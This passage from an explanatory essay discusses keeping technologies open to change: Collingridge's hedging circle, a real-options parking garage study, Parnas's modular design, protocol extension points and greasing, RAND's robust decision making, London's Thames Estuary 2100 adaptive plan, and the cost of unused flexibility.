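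Collingridge's account of electricity planning shows how a technology becomes hard to change. Planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast demand generously and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the generous forecast came true and seemed to justify the next one. Planners counted only shortages as errors, which made another large station look safer than smaller plants or more efficient appliances. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Comparing forecasts with results would not have exposed the mistake, because the forecasts were accurate.

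Genus and Stirling report the criticism that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. Engineers and users often work out together what a device is for while it is still in development, and a contrast between "too early" and "too late" leaves out this stage. Their own main criticism is that Collingridge did not explain who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions when companies and officials have more power. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change that require large changes soon. The tension is real, but speed and flexibility do not always conflict. A country can install many small solar plants quickly and stop if they disappoint.

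### A garage with strong columns

Engineers can sometimes calculate the value of keeping a design easy to change. De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006) did this in *Real Options by Spreadsheet* for a parking garage loosely modelled on one at Bluewater, an English shopping centre. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later step such as adding a floor.

Each level of the garage holds 200 cars. Forecast demand is 750 spaces when it opens and another 750 within ten years. An occupied space earns $10,000 a year, every space costs $2,000 a year to run, occupied or not, and the land costs $3.6 million a year. The owner discounts future money at 12 percent a year, so $1.12 next year counts the same as $1 today. If demand follows the forecast, the best garage has six levels and a net present value (discounted income minus discounted costs) of $6.24 million.

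The researchers then simulated 2,000 possible courses of demand, which could be up to 50 percent above or below the forecast. On average, the same garage was worth only $2.87 million. High and low demand were equally likely, but they did not cancel out, because a full garage cannot sell more spaces. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 600 cars or 1,800. The average, 1,200, would exactly fill six levels and bring in $12 million a year. But the garage earns $6 million when demand is low and $12 million when it is high, an average of $9 million. Rent and running costs are $6 million either way, so the expected yearly surplus is $3 million, half the surplus at average demand.

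A five-level garage did slightly better, at $2.94 million. The best design had only four levels, but its footings and columns were strong enough to carry more levels, which added 5 percent, or about $0.7 million, to the construction cost. In the simulation, the owner added a level whenever demand had exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| Millions of dollars | Six levels | Four levels with strong columns |
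|---|---|---|
| Initial construction cost | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Average value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Value near the worst end of the simulations | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Value near the best end | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The $2.25 million gain is after paying for the columns. Little of it comes from choosing a better fixed size, since the five-level garage gained only $0.07 million. The owner could have paid about four times as much for the columns before the five-level garage became the better choice.

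The model leaves out the cost of closing spaces while builders work overhead, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. The expansion rule was also crude, and in one simulated case the owner ended up with 1,800 spaces for 1,598 cars. A more careful rule might have made the option worth more.

### Hiding what may change

Programmers can also decide in advance which parts of a program will be easy to change. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) shows how, using a program that makes an index. The program takes each title, repeatedly moves the first word to the end, and sorts all the resulting lines alphabetically. "The Clay Tablet" also appears as "Clay Tablet The" and "Tablet The Clay", so readers can look it up under any of its words.

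For a program that reads titles, shifts their words, sorts the lines and prints them, Parnas started from a list of decisions that were likely to change and gave each one to a single module that hides it from the others. Only the storage module depends on how the text is laid out in memory, so if the printing module needs the third letter of a word, it calls the storage module to get it. Parnas expected most programmers to make each step a separate module, but then every module works directly on the stored text and depends on its exact layout.

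| Decision that may change | Modules affected if divided by steps | Modules affected if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the incoming titles | One | One |
| Keeping all the text in memory | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines, not the lines themselves | Shifting, sorting and printing | One |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | Sorting and printing | One |

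A programmer who uses this method has to suspect that the storage layout will change but does not have to know what will replace it. That takes much less foresight than predicting the price and size of future memory.

Parnas acknowledged that constant requests between modules could slow the program down, and proposed tools that would copy the necessary instructions into place. Compilers now do much of this automatically. He also found a mistake in his own design. He had specified the order in which the shifting module would supply its lines, although the other modules did not need to know it. Specifying the order ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted.

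His evidence was reasoning about small programs and some student projects, and he acknowledged that his judgment that the new division was easier to understand was subjective. The division also protects only against the listed kinds of change. Every module in both versions handles lines, words and characters, so neither version could easily be adapted to index photographs.

### Extension points that stop working

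Computers on the internet exchange messages by following shared rules called protocols. No single team can rewrite these rules the way it can rewrite its own program, because millions of machines with different owners have to keep understanding one another while the rules change. Protocol designers therefore reserve extension points, places in a message where later versions can put something new. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), also known as RFC 9170, explains why many extension points do not work when someone finally needs them.

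In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a browser used to announce the newest version it supported, and the server had to reply with the newest version that both supported. The design was sound, but some servers implemented it wrongly, and their errors caused no problems until browsers announced a newer version. Too many connections then failed, so the designers of TLS 1.3 had to choose a different mechanism.

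A few faulty machines can stop a change, because no browser maker wants to release a product that fails more often than its rivals. TCP Fast Open, a proposed way to open connections faster, failed on very few network paths, but those failures were enough to prevent its deployment. Designers of the internet's address system set aside about 268 million addresses, one in 16 of the total, for unspecified future use. Nobody has managed to use them, partly because manufacturers may treat a reserved value in different ways when its meaning is undefined.

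Thomson and Pauly conclude that the only reliable way to keep an extension point working is to use it. Email programs constantly receive header fields they do not recognise and have to ignore them, so people can still add new ones easily. Where real extensions are rare, browsers can send meaningless reserved values at random, a practice called greasing. A server that mishandles these values then fails early, while its makers can still fix it. But greasing exercises only part of the mechanism, and it would not have helped with the way TLS chose versions. Thomson and Pauly also recommend having a few general extension points that everyone uses rather than many specialised ones.

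An extension point can still work after years of disuse. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, had a simple rule that devices should discard any message whose version they did not recognise. Years later, old devices followed this rule, and the new versions spread without trouble.

The socket in the apartment lock could fail in the same way. If the company fits the same reader for ten years, its programmers may write software that works only with that reader, and nobody will find out until the first replacement arrives. The company could avoid this by selling two kinds of reader from the start. The advice to use encryption schemes that people can replace quickly has the same weakness, since a replacement that nobody has practised may not be quick.

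### Searching thousands of futures

The garage calculation needed probabilities for demand. For many long-term decisions, such probabilities are unknown or disputed. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed robust decision making at RAND for these cases. They use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

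An analyst using the method looks for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many futures and by several people's standards of success, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. The team first lists the available actions, the uncertainties outside its control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. A computer then combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios and identifies where each plan does badly. The team changes the plan to deal with those failures and runs the scenarios again. Finally, the decision makers judge whether the futures in which the plan still fails are likely enough to be worth guarding against.

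Scenario planners can write only a few scenarios, so they leave out some combinations of the uncertainties. The British AI scenarios, for example, include none with both fast progress and good security. A computer that works through every combination also covers the missing ones.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They found no robust fixed policy. They then tried policies that respond to events, and arrived at one that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts its measures every year to reach them, as long as the cost stays within limits. It did well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, judged by four sets of values. Finally, they asked colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, added these to the model and tested the policy again.

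Lempert and colleagues describe the computer as "a prosthesis for the imagination". The description fits in that a computer can examine a million combinations of uncertainties, which no person could do. But it combines only the uncertainties that somebody has put into the model, and in this study people supplied the surprises. A garage model that varies only the number of cars will never produce a future in which the city bans them. Lempert and colleagues made no policy recommendations because their analysis lacked the necessary detail. They also judged the chosen policy mainly with the kind of model they had used to design it, so the demonstration cannot show that the method leads to better decisions in practice.

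### London's flood defences

Adaptive pathways apply similar thinking to projects that last for decades. Planners work out several possible sequences of action, decide what to monitor, and set a deadline for each choice. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes its plan for London, first published in 2012, as an early example of this approach. The estuary's defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against sea surges, and hundreds of kilometres of walls and embankments.

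The Environment Agency monitors the estuary, reviews the results every five years and updates the plan every ten. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, it tracks the rate of sea-level rise, the condition of the defences, and the number of people, homes and businesses in the area. Tracking people and buildings is a sensible precaution, since earlier levee builders had not expected people to settle behind their levees.

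The first full review changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

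The agency's view of the options for the barrier also changed. In 2012 it favoured either improving the existing barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 all the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept them all open, including a barrier at Gravesend Reach and areas for storing floodwater. It will reassess them by 2030. If it had committed in 2012, it would have given up options that now look about as good.

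An adaptive plan still needs a forecast, but over a shorter period. Suppose a river wall can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes 20 years to replace. If the sea rises by half a centimetre a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during the work, so planners can wait until it has risen 50 centimetres before starting. At one and a half centimetres a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during the work, so they must start once it has risen 30. If they waited for 50 centimetres and the sea then began rising at the faster rate, the wall would be inadequate after about seven years, with 13 years of work left. Planners therefore need to know how fast the sea could rise over the next 20 years, but not its level in 2100.

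London may now face this difficulty. In August 2026 the agency added a summary of its 15-year review to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month the Russian news agency РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Britain will have to replace the barrier 20 years earlier than planned because of climate change. The 2023 plan set the decision for 2040 and required the chosen option to be working by 2070, 30 years later. If the new date is 2050 and the work still takes 30 years, the agency should have decided in 2020. It may be able to build faster, and its five-yearly reviews at least revealed the problem while there was time to respond.

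### Paying for flexibility nobody uses

Flexibility costs money, and people often never use it. A course reading from MIT OpenCourseWare calls flexibility that nobody turns out to need "money down the drain", and compares three ways to build a bridge. The city can build one deck, two decks, or one deck strong enough to support a second later. The reading gives the costs as symbols, so the following values are illustrative, and *p* is the chance that the city will need a second deck.

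| Design | Cost now ($ million) | Cost later if the city needs a second deck | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary deck | 100 | 110 | 100 + 110*p* |
| One strengthened deck | 115 | 60 | 115 + 60*p* |
| Two decks | 160 | 0 | 160 |

The ordinary deck is cheapest if *p* is below 30 percent, two decks are cheapest if it is above 75 percent, and the strengthened deck is cheapest in between. Flexibility is therefore not worth paying for when designers are fairly sure what will happen. Discounting would raise both thresholds, because it makes later spending count for less.

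Portugal paid considerably more to make its bridge over the mouth of the Tagus strong enough to carry trains one day. The bridge opened in 1966, and trains began to cross it in 1999. As de Neufville and colleagues point out, later engineers could connect it to an urban railway that nobody had designed when the bridge was built. But people usually remember the cases in which such an option was used, and there is no comparable list of bridges that were strengthened for a second deck and never got one.

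An unused option may still have been a good purchase, just as fire insurance is worth having in a house that never burns down. But the same argument could excuse any waste. A company can check itself by recording its estimated chance of using each option when it pays for it. If its estimates are consistently 30 percent but it uses only one option in 20, it is paying too much.

In software, an unused feature keeps costing money because programmers have to understand it, test it and work around it. Many of them follow the slogan "You aren't gonna need it" and add a feature only when a user asks for it. The history of TLS supports this approach. One part of TLS lets a browser tell a server which site it wants, and the protocol's designers allowed for several types of name. They defined only one, the ordinary domain name, and programmers handled the rest so inconsistently that, according to Thomson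 and Pauly, people have given up hope of adding another.

The slogan is a weaker objection to Parnas's method, which adds no features but rearranges code the program needs anyway, so that a later change affects less of it. The strong columns are in between, since the owner pays for the strength but not for the floors. Designers who want to limit the burden can choose arrangements like these over finished features that nobody has requested yet.

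### What designers still have to imagine

Designers still have to guess which parts will change. The garage designers thought more cars might come, so they paid for columns. The columns would be useless if shoppers stopped driving, and a team that had never considered that possibility would have had no reason to pay for anything else.

The small first stage, by contrast, limits the damage whatever the reason for low demand. Near the worst end of the simulations, the owner of the four-level garage loses about half as much as the owner of the six-level one, whether the cause is a recession, a rival shopping centre or something nobody has thought of. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep fixed costs low, and it requires no list of possible futures. But small units usually cost more for what they produce, and some things, such as a tidal barrier, are useless until they are complete.

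General-purpose options also cope better with surprises than specific ones. An email header can carry any name and value, so people have used it for purposes its designers never listed. A door socket that supplies power and data could take a fingerprint reader, a camera or a device not yet invented, whereas a slot shaped for next year's card reader could take only that reader.

Flexibility also helps only if somebody acts on it later. The Environment Agency owns 12 percent of the flood defences in the Thames estuary, so its plan depends on landowners and councils doing work that the agency cannot do for them. An option can also lapse because records are lost. The next owner of the garage can add a fifth level only if somebody has kept the drawings that show how much the columns will carry.
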